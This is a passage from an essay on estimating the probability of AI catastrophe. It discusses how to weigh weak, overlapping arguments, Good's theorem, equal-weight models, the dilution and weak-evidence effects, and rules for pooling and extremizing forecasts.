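| Power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems will seek it | AI systems do not pursue goals of their own |
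| Humans marginalized gorillas by being more intelligent | AI systems do not pursue goals of their own |
| Competing companies will release systems before they are safe | People notice failures and correct them in time |
| People will hand over decisions that they can no longer check | People notice failures and correct them in time |
| Many AI researchers are worried | The researchers' reasons are the five above |

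If AI systems turn out to be more like tools that carry out instructions, the first three arguments all lose most of their force together. The next two would still apply, because people could still come to depend on tools they don't understand. The sixth, that researchers are worried, adds little for someone who has already considered the other five, since the researchers have presumably heard them too. The six arguments therefore count as roughly two separate ones. The grouping isn't exact, since an unsafe system does more damage if it also has bad goals, but 11% is probably a better answer here than 37%.

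A shared assumption also limits how much a group of arguments can change a forecast. Suppose each of six arguments has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if AI systems pursue goals of their own, and is worthless if they don't. The forecaster gives that assumption a 50% chance, and her estimate without the arguments is 5%. Her forecast is then half of 37% plus half of 5%, or about 21%. Twenty such arguments would raise it to 52%, and no number of them could raise it above 52.5%, whereas twenty independent arguments of the same strength would raise it above 99%. Once she has heard a few of these arguments, she would learn more from evidence about the assumption than from another argument that depends on it.

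### Sinick's defence of weak arguments

Jonah Sinick's *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (2013) recommends relying on many independent weak arguments when nobody can settle a question with clear evidence. Sinick, who trained as a mathematician, used to look for one fairly strong argument on each important question, including whether philanthropists should fund work on AI risk. Any single argument on that question depended on inputs such as what kind of AI people would build by default, and his conclusion kept changing as he learned more about them. He noticed that new information supported other people's earlier views more often than his own. He had dismissed some of their arguments as too weak to mention, but came to think these people were right to combine them.

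His main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. He gives six arguments for it:

- Graduates in these subjects earn more.
- Many of the best-paid jobs require quantitative skills.
- The subjects attract intelligent students, so a degree in one signals intelligence to employers.
- Objective marking gives students practice in testing their beliefs.
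- Conventional wisdom supports the claim.
- His contrarian friends have never disputed it.

Each argument has an obvious rejoinder. For example, the graduates might have earned more anyway because they were abler or had richer parents. But if each rejoinder has an even chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all six succeed only about 1.5% of the time. Sinick doesn't fully trust that figure because the rejoinders overlap, and he ends up about 90% confident in the conclusion.

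The 1.5% is the chance that every argument fails, not the chance that the claim is false. Even if one weak argument holds, it raises the odds only slightly. Likelihood ratios give a better check on Sinick's answer. Someone who starts at 50% and hears six independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, should end up at 92%, close to his figure. If the six amount to only three independent arguments, she should end up at 77%.

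Sinick chose this example to illustrate independence, but its arguments overlap a good deal, and fewer than three of them may be independent. One critic objected that the first two are hardly independent, because the higher earnings of quantitative graduates come partly from those well-paid jobs. Sinick suspects that the conventional wisdom rests on the same correlation between degrees and earnings, and his friends' silence may only mean that they had heard the conventional wisdom too.

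He accepts that shared causes are the greatest danger for his method. He gives the example of an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, her colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks sound to her and impressive people are joining. A bubble could produce all four observations, in which case what seemed to be four separate reasons to invest would be a single reason for caution.

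Critics raised two further objections. The first is that a motivated person can always invent more weak arguments, but motivation doesn't make a rigorous argument any easier to construct. The second is that a plain list of premises doesn't show whether the conclusion needs all of them or only one.

Sinick replied that people should use both methods, and that four to eight weak arguments are often enough. He also suggested deriving several independent predictions about what the world would look like if the claim were true, then checking them. This is an improvement because the forecaster has to choose her tests before she knows the results. It is harder to apply to AI catastrophe than to graduates' pay, since most of the available predictions are about present systems and would be nearly as likely to come true if no catastrophe followed.

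Sinick's evidence that the method works is his impression of people he knew, and he gives no record of their forecasts. His arithmetic does show that nobody can dismiss a case just because each part is weak. Relying on a single strong argument also creates a kind of overlap problem, because every step depends on the same model of the world.

### Limiting the influence of each argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related contrast in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model, makes her best guess at each part of it and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. She then combines the conclusions, limiting how much the most uncertain ones can affect her choice.

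Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker halves her estimate of the vaccine charity's benefits twice, to allow for optimistic evidence and possible incompetence. She cuts her estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. She still prefers the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, as it could easily be when it includes the lives of people on other planets. The cluster thinker treats that whole calculation as one weak argument for the space charity. She chooses the vaccine charity because experts favor it and it is a better organization with a better track record.

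The cap applies to the size of a claim as well as to its direction. If a very uncertain argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, Karnofsky gives it no more influence than if the figure were ten. His main reason is that one bad number can ruin a long calculation. He mentions an argument for cryonics with ten conditions, each given a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer is wrong by a factor of tens of thousands. He also thinks a drunk person who has reasoned her way to jumping off something high should distrust the whole conclusion rather than adjust it, because she would make the adjustments with the same impaired judgment.

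Probability theory supports a version of this cap. If a claim is true, the chance of encountering an argument this good for it can't exceed 1. If people produce equally impressive arguments for at least 10% of false claims of this kind, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, even if the argument, taken at face value, would make the conclusion a million times more likely. The limit depends on how often such arguments mislead people, so a forecaster should raise it for arguments she can check.

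GiveWell's post drew objections from several people who share many of GiveWell's aims. Robert Wiblin imagined astronomers discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than thought. The case for leaving the Earth would seem enormously stronger, but a cluster thinker who had already given it top marks for importance would not change her mind. He conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases where the most is at stake. Nick Beckstead made a similar point with a workplace example, arguing that several trivial reasons, such as rudeness and company policy, shouldn't outweigh a reason to fear a nuclear meltdown, even if the trivial reasons are more certain.

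Karnofsky replied to Beckstead that an argument's certainty sets only an upper limit on its influence. A moderately certain argument can have a lot of influence if it concerns something important, and only an extremely uncertain one must have little. This handles the meltdown case if the worry is at least moderately well founded. Karnofsky has also said that he at first underestimated some people's views about the most serious global catastrophic risks, which looked to him like naive chains of logic until he learned how much research had gone into them. If he had capped the influence of those views based on his first impressions, he would have kept them out of his decisions for too long.

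Beckstead also worried about rationalization. Someone with ten reasons for an opinion can lose one and say she has nine left, and critics rarely have the patience to refute several at once. He recommends reviewing the remaining reasons whenever one is badly weakened, which is also a good way to find overlap. If the same objection weakens four of the other nine, she had fewer than ten independent reasons to begin with.

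Overlap is a problem for Karnofsky's method too. Owen Cotton-Barratt examined a formal model that accompanied the post and pointed out that someone with two models of a question might notice a slight variation on the first and add it as a third. She has learned almost nothing, but the combined answer shifts towards the two similar models. Karnofsky agreed that his simplified version assumes independence, "which isn't right", and so exaggerates how much each additional model helps. A cap makes this worse in one respect, because if each argument can at most double the odds, an advocate who presents one argument as three can multiply them by eight.

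Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for choosing between actions, and says a cluster thinker may reach a decision without settling her beliefs about any of the underlying questions. He prefers sequence thinking for exploring ideas, because other people can see its assumptions and criticize them. Because cluster thinking is a method for making decisions, someone who wants a probability of AI catastrophe can't simply adopt it, but she can borrow its habit of comparing several models. If two models give wildly different answers, Cotton-Barratt advises looking for the mistake in one of them rather than settling on a figure halfway between.

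### One bit for all the weak arguments

Logan Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* (2024) applies an extreme version of the overlap test to AI. Zoellner puts the probability of doom at 2% to 20%. He calls an argument bad if it is a long list of claims, most of them without evidence, and his standard example is Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*. A weak argument, in his sense, is that artificial general intelligence will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that such an intelligence could therefore doom us all. He ignores the bad arguments and counts the weak ones together as a single bit of evidence, because he considers them rewordings of one another.

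He starts from 13%, the price at the time on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for AI wiping out humanity before 2100. He says that one bit raises this to 30%, but the correct answer is 23%. A probability of 13% is odds of 13 to 87, or about 0.15. One bit doubles that to 0.30, which is still odds, and converting it back into a probability gives 0.30/1.30, or 23%. Reaching 30% would take about 1.5 bits.

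Even 23% is probably too high on his own assumptions. He adds the bit as if no Manifold bettor had heard the argument that powerful AI might be dangerous, which he offers as a generous case. If the bettors had all heard it and given it exactly one bit, their estimate without it would have been about 7%, and the 13% would already be the final answer. Falling back on a survey of experts can lead to the same double counting.

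One bit of evidence for all the arguments together is too little if some of them don't assume that AI systems behave unpredictably. A commenter listed catastrophes that don't depend on an AI's goals, such as a person using a narrow system to design a virus, or an AI arms race leading to a world war. These could happen even if AI were perfectly predictable. If Zoellner's weak arguments amounted to three independent ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the market had ignored them all, the probability would rise from 13% to about 34%. He is right that most of the arguments overlap, but he doesn't go through them to see how much.

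Several people who replied to Zoellner accepted that the arguments for doom are weak but said that the arguments for survival are just as weak. One commenter compared the debate to people arguing, before the internal combustion engine was invented, about whether humans could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. Both sides could have found decent arguments, but the answer depended on engineering and on the driver. The commenter concluded that without detailed work on specific scenarios, a forecast depends almost entirely on the forecaster's prior. This seems correct. If the arguments on both sides are equally weak, a forecaster should stay close to her prior, and Zoellner can fairly do so. But the weakness of the arguments doesn't justify either his prior of 13% or the 50% that the commenter preferred for the long run.

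Another reply was that most arguments for almost any claim are bad or weak, even when the claim is true. If so, we would expect to see what Zoellner's title describes whether or not AI is dangerous, so that observation has a likelihood ratio near 1.

The dispute about how long an argument should be was more confused. Zoellner wants an argument that fits into a sentence or two, because every extra detail is another chance to be wrong. When a commenter offered a longer case, which drew on war, crime, propaganda and commercial competition, he replied that even if ten points each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 5%. The commenter objected that parts of the case were alternatives, so one could fail without affecting the others. Zoellner's calculation is correct if the conclusion needs all ten points. If they are ten separate reasons, a forecaster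 should expect seven or eight to be sound, and each sound one shifts the odds by its own likelihood ratio.

Other commenters pointed out that length depends largely on what a reader already knows. Someone new to the subject needs pages of explanation that an expert could skip, and the extra pages don't make the conclusion less likely. One of the sceptics in the thread agreed, but added that brevity doesn't make a conclusion more likely either. The relevant measure is how many premises the conclusion needs, including unstated ones. By that measure, Zoellner's two-sentence limit would favour arguments that had left out their assumptions.

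### Looking for the opposite list

Zoellner also has a better reason for distrusting long lists. If someone gives him a hundred arguments for one side, he says, he could write a hundred for the other, and he has no reason to think the first author looked at both sides. For example, a commenter in the thread argued that AI could cause a mass extinction in dozens of independent ways, and that at 10% each, at least one is more than 99% likely to happen. (This takes at least 44 ways.) Zoellner answered with the same argument about dozens of ways AI could prevent a mass extinction.

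His parody shows that the length of such a list proves very little. But the two lists don't simply cancel out, because an AI that prevents a pandemic does nothing to stop a different AI from seizing power. The commenter made a similar point about medicine, saying that there are a thousand ways to die and a thousand cures, and everyone still dies. Zoellner replied that humanity could also die out without artificial general intelligence, so anyone estimating the risk of extinction with it has to count the dangers it removes as well as the ones it creates.

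A simple model shows how much a forecast can depend on the counterarguments missing from a list. Suppose that each independent consideration about AI has a 60% chance of pointing towards catastrophe if catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. A consideration that points towards catastrophe then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one that points away has a ratio of 1/1.5. Suppose also that a forecaster with a 5% prior for catastrophe reads a list of six arguments for it. The right forecast depends on how many arguments against it an equally thorough search would find.

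| Arguments for | Arguments against | Combined ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 11.4 | 37% |
| 6 | 3 | 3.4 | 15% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 9 | 0.3 | 1.5% |

All four forecasts are consistent with the list she has read. If she doesn't know whether anyone has looked for the opposite arguments, she can't tell which row applies to her. Readers of a sceptic's list of six reasons for calm have the same problem. The filters that favour alarming or reassuring arguments are therefore a bigger problem for a list than for a single argument, because they bias every item on it.

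Some lists collect arguments against AI risk, including the counterarguments that AI Impacts published. *Against AI as an existential risk* gathers reassuring arguments and tries to make them as convincing as possible, but its author told critics that he found them valid to varying degrees and that the best arguments for a position can still be pretty bad. One reader replied that he ought to say which ones he believed. The reader had a point, because a list compiled to persuade doesn't show how much of it would survive a fair assessment. Sinick advises asking people who hold the opposite view for their weak arguments, then considering both lists together.

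Readers don't naturally make these corrections. The University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which people who cared little about an issue found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. People who cared more, and so read more carefully, were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three, but less by nine weak ones. The first group seems to have counted the arguments without judging them. The second group's reaction is harder to assess, because even a weak argument slightly favours its conclusion. Hearing more weak arguments shouldn't lower a forecast unless they reveal something else, such as that the person making the case searched hard and found nothing better.

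### How many sources are 241 models?

Overlap affects forecasts as well as arguments. Zoellner was reassured that prediction markets and expert surveys gave similar figures for AI doom, because the agreement suggested to him that neither method was badly flawed. A commenter replied that the agreement showed only that the two are highly correlated. People who bet on the question have probably read the surveys, and the people who answer surveys follow the same public debate.

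Kauk's November 2026 study is a much larger example of such agreement. Its 241 language models gave a median answer of 10%, and their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 points among the researchers who answered the same question. If the models' errors were independent, their average would have a standard error of only about 0.3 points, which would be extraordinary precision for a forecast of an unprecedented event.

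Statisticians have a formula for how much such an average is worth. If the errors of *n* forecasts all have the same size and the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, 241 models are equivalent to about ten independent forecasts, and with a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to two. Adding more models hardly helps, since even a million models with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to no more than two independent forecasts.

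Nobody can calculate the correlation of the models' errors, because nobody knows the correct answer. Their close agreement doesn't reveal it either, since they could all be right or all have absorbed the same mistake. Other facts suggest that the correlation is high. The models come from only 33 developers, and models from one developer often share data and training methods. Different developers also train on much of the same public text. The models' answers have also grown more alike, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released later.

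The models' estimates probably aren't just copies of one survey result. The median in the 2023 wave was 5%, and AI Impacts didn't publish the 10% from the 2024 wave until September 2026, after many of the models had come out. But the models' estimates and the researchers' may both reflect figures from the same public debate. If so, a forecaster who starts from the researchers' median and raises her estimate because the models' estimates agree is counting that debate twice.

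Estimates in the study rose with the price of the model, and this pattern might contain some independent information because more expensive models tend to be more capable. The typical estimate was 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and 13.2% for those that cost $16, a difference of about one bit. More capable models may estimate the danger more accurately, but they may also reflect more of what worried people have written. Kauk also warns that price is an imperfect measure of capability. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates.

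Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published figures from the training data. This applies the overlap test again, with the published figures as the shared assumption. Suppose a developer trained a few models without those figures and they still answered about 10%. Their answers might reflect the general mood of the debate, but they would be better evidence than answers from another 241 models trained in the usual way.

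## Are weak considerations better left out than given a small weight?

A forecaster who ignores a long list of weak, overlapping arguments is in effect giving each one a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which is as definite a judgment as giving it 1.2. Whether 1 is the better judgment depends on how well she can estimate the ratio, and on how weak evidence affects her thinking once she considers it.

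In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the principle of total evidence, which is that people should use all the evidence they have when they estimate a probability. The principle is hard to justify, though it sounds obvious. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave an example in 1931. A card from an ordinary pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But it has a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. Both figures are correct given the information behind them. Almost anyone would rather use the second to place a bet, and philosophers wanted to know why.

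### Good's theorem

In the best-known answer, a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers a rational person's expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof and shows that Hosiasson and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached similar results decades earlier.

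For example, suppose the town on the river can buy a temporary barrier for $700,000 that would prevent $10 million of flood damage. At the base rate of 5%, the expected damage is $500,000, so a town that never checks for snow won't buy the barrier. Now suppose heavy snow falls before 60% of flood years and 30% of other years. A town that checks will see heavy snow 31.5% of the time. Its chance of a flood is then 9.5% and the expected damage is about $952,000, so it buys the barrier. In years without heavy snow, the chance is 2.9%, so it doesn't. Its average cost, including flood damage, is $420,500 a year, which is $79,500 less than if it never checked. If the barrier cost $1 million, the town wouldn't buy it either way, so checking would make no difference to its average cost.

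The general proof needs only one more step. Let f(j, k) be the probability of seeing evidence k, multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that evidence. Someone who doesn't look has to choose one action for every k, and someone who looks can choose a different action for each:

without looking: max over j of [ f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … ]

after looking: [ max over j of f(j, 1) ] + [ max over j of f(j, 2) ] + …

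The second line can't be smaller than the first, because a person who looks can take the same action whatever she sees. It is larger if some result would change her choice.

One objection is that Good justified collecting new evidence, whereas Carnap's principle concerns evidence people already have. Good replied that the evidence someone has is like a record, and that consulting the record is an observation that takes almost no effort. The theorem also covers forecasting, if we treat stating a probability as the action and a score that rewards honest, accurate forecasts as the utility.

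The theorem assumes that looking at the evidence is free and does not itself change the outcome. It also assumes that the forecaster has a probability for each piece of evidence under each hypothesis, and is certain she will update on it correctly. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes part of this by extending the result to evidence she isn't sure of. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that rationality can require someone to refuse free and relevant information if she is unsure whether she will update correctly. Teachers refuse such information when they mark essays without looking at the names. A name might be evidence of an essay's quality, but they expect to give it too much weight.

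Good's theorem also measures the benefit by the person's own probabilities. Suppose an official in the town wrongly believes that heavy snow is twenty times as common before flood years as before other years. When she sees snow, she will put the chance of a flood at 51% and pay $3 million for a barrier that is worth about $952,000. Judged by her own probabilities, looking at the mountains was beneficial, but the town would have been better off if she hadn't looked.

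### How bad a guess has to be

A forecaster who has to guess a likelihood ratio can compare her likely error with the error from leaving the argument out. If the correct ratio is 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, leaving the argument out makes her forecast 0.58 bits too low. A guess of 1.2 makes it only 0.32 bits too low, which is better than leaving the argument out. A guess of 2.25 makes it 0.58 bits too high, which is as bad as leaving the argument out, and a guess of 4 makes it 1.4 bits too high.

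Measured in bits, a guessed weight is better than exclusion if it has the right direction and is less than twice the correct size. A forecaster who gives weak arguments small weights can easily meet these conditions. Exclusion is better if she can't tell which way an argument points, or if she knows that vivid arguments make her overshoot by far more than that.

Small errors can compound over a long list of arguments. Suppose someone who starts at 5% reads twenty worthless arguments for catastrophe, each with a correct likelihood ratio of 1. She cautiously gives each a ratio of 1.2 and multiplies them. The combined ratio is 38, and her forecast rises to 67%. Errors in both directions would mostly have cancelled out, but every argument on her list favors catastrophe, so all her errors raise the forecast. The case for leaving out weak arguments is therefore strongest when someone can't distinguish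 them from worthless ones and has collected them all from one side.

### Equal weights

Psychologists have studied the closely related problem of how to combine several imperfect indicators when nobody knows exactly how much each one matters. The usual statistical method, regression, estimates the best weight for each indicator from past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examines the alternative of putting the indicators on a common scale and adding them up.

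In one of Dawes's examples, professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. Dawes tried to predict the ratings from three facts in each student's application: an entrance exam score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. The next table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for this and four other comparisons. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were useless, and 1 means they were perfect.

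| What people tried to predict | Average human judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

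Equal weights beat the average judge every time and beat regression in three of the four cases where Dawes could compare them. The 0.19 in the fourth row, for the admissions committee, is less certain than the rest because it covers only 23 students. Even random weights did at least as well as the average judge, as long as each indicator pointed in the right direction. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same indicators tend to give similar results. For two unrelated indicators X and Y, for example, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

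*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) points out that these comparisons were slightly unfair. Researchers had fitted the regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, but had not tested equal weights in the same way. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) did so on 20 data sets, with tasks such as guessing which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Equal weights still did slightly better, with 69% of predictions correct compared with 68% for regression. Equal weights tend to do well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases for each indicator, and when the indicators are correlated.

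Equal weighting gives the weakest indicator as much influence as the strongest, so these results don't show that ignoring information improves forecasts, although people sometimes cite them as evidence for that. The only information equal weighting ignores is people's opinions about which indicators matter more. Any exclusion happens earlier, when an expert decides which indicators to list. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing indicators and bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then rated each case's overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

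### Stopping at the first good reason

A rule called "take the best" does leave weak considerations out. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule works as follows:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, think of the most reliable clue to a city's size, such as being the national capital.
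3. If the clue favours one city, choose that city and ignore everything else you know.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next most reliable clue. If you run out of clues, guess.

One clue was whether a city has a football team in the top league. When only one of two cities has such a team, that city is the larger one 87% of the time. Under take the best, weaker clues that favor the other city cannot outweigh this one, however many there are.

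Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine clues and all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who knew different amounts about the cities and tested each one on all 3,403 possible pairs. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take the best was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% for regression and 65.6% for counting the clues in each city's favour. It looked up, on average, fewer than 6 of up to 20 facts per question. Two other methods, which also counted clues against a city, were right only about 62% of the time. They sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over one she had, which accounted for the whole gap.

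Take the best also did slightly better than its rivals on the 20 later sets of data, with 71% correct. Because it doesn't estimate exact weights, it is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. It does depend on using the most reliable clues first, though. When the researchers tried the clues in random order, its average on the city questions fell to 64.7%.

There are options between full weighting and none. A blog post that shares Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests starting from equal weights and letting the data change each one by a limited amount, although its author had never tried it. Equal weighting is the extreme in which the data can't change the weights at all, and ordinary regression is the extreme in which the changes have no limit. If a moderate limit does better than either extreme, as some simulations suggest,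 these rules succeed because they limit unreliable weights, and a forecaster can do that without discarding anything.

### From cities to a single catastrophe

All of these tests scored many predictions against known answers. Dawes considered the objection that his results might not hold for important outcomes in the distant future. He granted that this was possible but said nobody had given a reason to expect it. The distant future is harder to predict both for people and for simple formulas, so human judgment would become more accurate than a formula only if the formula's accuracy fell faster.

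Equal weighting is reasonable for predicting students' careers because we know that intelligence and past achievement both help. For AI catastrophe, people dispute which direction some indicators point. Rapid progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but it might also provide better tools for finding flaws in AI systems. If a forecaster gets the direction of such an indicator wrong, equal weighting makes that mistake affect her forecast as much as her best evidence does.

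The tests also measured how well methods rank or choose between options, not how well they estimate probabilities. A correlation shows how well a method ranks applicants, and the "take the best" heuristic picks the larger of two cities without estimating the size of either. Dawes defended this kind of measure by arguing that most social choices involve selecting the best of several options. A score made from equally weighted arguments might show which of two policies or scenarios is more dangerous, but it can't show whether the danger is 2% or 40%. To get a probability, a forecaster still needs a prior and likelihood ratios.

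Take-the-best also requires ranking arguments by how often they have been right, which nobody can do for arguments about AI catastrophe. A forecaster who relied on her single best argument would be choosing the one she found most persuasive.

These studies do suggest that fine distinctions between weights are seldom worth the effort when there is little data. A forecaster who spends time deciding whether an argument deserves a ratio of 1.3 or 1.6 would probably do better to give all her independent weak arguments the same modest ratio. She could use that time to decide which arguments to include and whether each one raises or lowers her estimate.

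### What weak evidence does to people

Another reason to leave weak considerations out is that people combine evidence badly. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley reported a "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details about a person weaken the influence of a relevant one.

An earlier experiment by the psychologist James Shanteau shows the effect with easily checked numbers. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back, and participants estimated the probability that it was the mostly white box. A white bead and a red bead cancel out, so drawing both should leave the estimate unchanged.

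| Beads so far | Correct probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84.5% | 60.6% |

The participants were too cautious from the start, and evidence that favoured neither box made them more so. They seem to have averaged the evidence rather than accumulated it. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change a forecast, but averaging in a neutral impression moves it towards 50%. Irrelevant details are therefore harmless if a forecaster writes down a likelihood ratio for each item, but a forecaster who forms one overall impression would do better to exclude them first.

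The effect is less regular than this experiment suggests. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart report two experiments on the 1981 finding. They conclude that the original irrelevant details had made the person seem less typical of the relevant category. Adding details can weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical of the category they are. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people's usual assumption that whatever they are told is relevant. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, doubt that the name fits. They asked people for likelihood ratios about simple images so that they could compare each answer with the correct one as well as with other answers.

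Dilution involves irrelevant information, but a reason that supports a conclusion can also make people think that conclusion less likely. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, who named this the weak evidence effect. Participants estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers of such cars a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who had not, although a separate group judged the tax credit to be evidence in favour. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) gives another of their questions, on whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, where the weak evidence was a Denver newspaper's endorsement of one Republican candidate in Colorado.

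Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman think people focus on the weak cause in front of them and forget stronger ones, such as the price of petrol. Alternatively, the participants may have been reasoning sensibly about whoever gave them the information. If a referee praises a mathematician only for her punctuality, a reader will assume there was nothing better to report. A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, argued that people should update on why someone chose to mention a fact as well as on the fact itself. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) formalize this explanation in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. Fernbach and his colleagues had tested a simple version of it and rejected it, so the cause remains in dispute.

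A weak argument from an advocate can be evidence against her claim, because it suggests that she looked for a strong argument and didn't find one. Suppose she would find a strong argument 80% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Hearing only a weak one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7, which lowers a listener's forecast from 50% to 22%. If the listener had instead come across the same argument in a random sample of facts, it would have raised the forecast slightly.

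Weak arguments about AI don't always backfire. In the main AI Impacts poll of the American public, more people raised their estimates after reading an argument than lowered them. A writer may still have good reason to leave her weakest points out of a persuasive essay, but she can use them in her own forecast.

### Pooling forecasts that disagree

Someone who combines other people's forecasts faces the same choice about extreme or doubtful ones. Suppose five people put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The table shows four ways of pooling their answers and how each result shifts if one of the extreme forecasters changes her mind.

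| Pooling rule | Original forecasts | If 60% becomes 90% | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

The same five opinions give anything from about 4% to 17%, depending on the rule used to combine them. The mean depends heavily on the most worried person, whose 60% supplies 12 of the 17 percentage points, but it would barely change if the lowest forecast were even lower. The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds, so a single careless forecast near zero can pull it down a long way. The other two rules ignore how extreme the outer forecasts are.

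The best rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. If exactly one of them has the right model, and each is equally likely to be that person, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their forecasts. Dropping the 60% forecast would then ignore a one-in-five chance that it is right. If the extreme answers probably come from people who misread the question or typed the wrong number, it is better to drop them or use the median. The geometric mean of odds is more suitable when everyone has seen the same evidence and made unrelated errors in judging its strength, because those errors tend to cancel when log-odds are averaged. With AI, all three explanations are probably true to some extent, so anyone reporting a pooled figure should state which rule produced it.

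An automatic rule for dropping extremes also ignores the quality of the forecasts. The person at 60% might be the only one who has studied the question, or the only one who hasn't. If nobody can tell which, reducing the influence of the outer forecasts is safer than deleting them. For rare disasters, a rule that always deletes the highest number will produce low pooled estimates whether or not they are correct.

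### Pushing a pooled forecast further

Sometimes a pooled forecast should be more extreme than the individual forecasts behind it. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each will answer 67%, and so will all four pooling rules. But someone who had seen all five pieces would multiply the ratios to get 32, and answer 97%. Forecasters therefore sometimes extremize a pooled forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. In this example the right power is 5, because the pooled odds are 2 to 1 and 2⁵ is 32.

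If the five people had all seen the same piece of evidence, the correct answer would have stayed at 67%, and any push would have counted that evidence more than once. People who forecast AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments, so their evidence overlaps heavily and the right power is probably close to 1. Small differences in the power also have large effects at low probabilities. For the five forecasts in the table, squaring the geometric mean of the odds would cut the pooled probability from 4.4% to 0.2%.

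Pushing away from 50% can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose five people share a prior of 1%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Each will answer about 2%, but someone with all the evidence would answer 24%. Squaring the odds would lower the pooled figure to about 0.04%, because the method treats 2% as evidence against catastrophe even though it is twice the prior. The push should be away from the shared prior, but forecasters of AI catastrophe don't agree on one.

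### Setting stories aside

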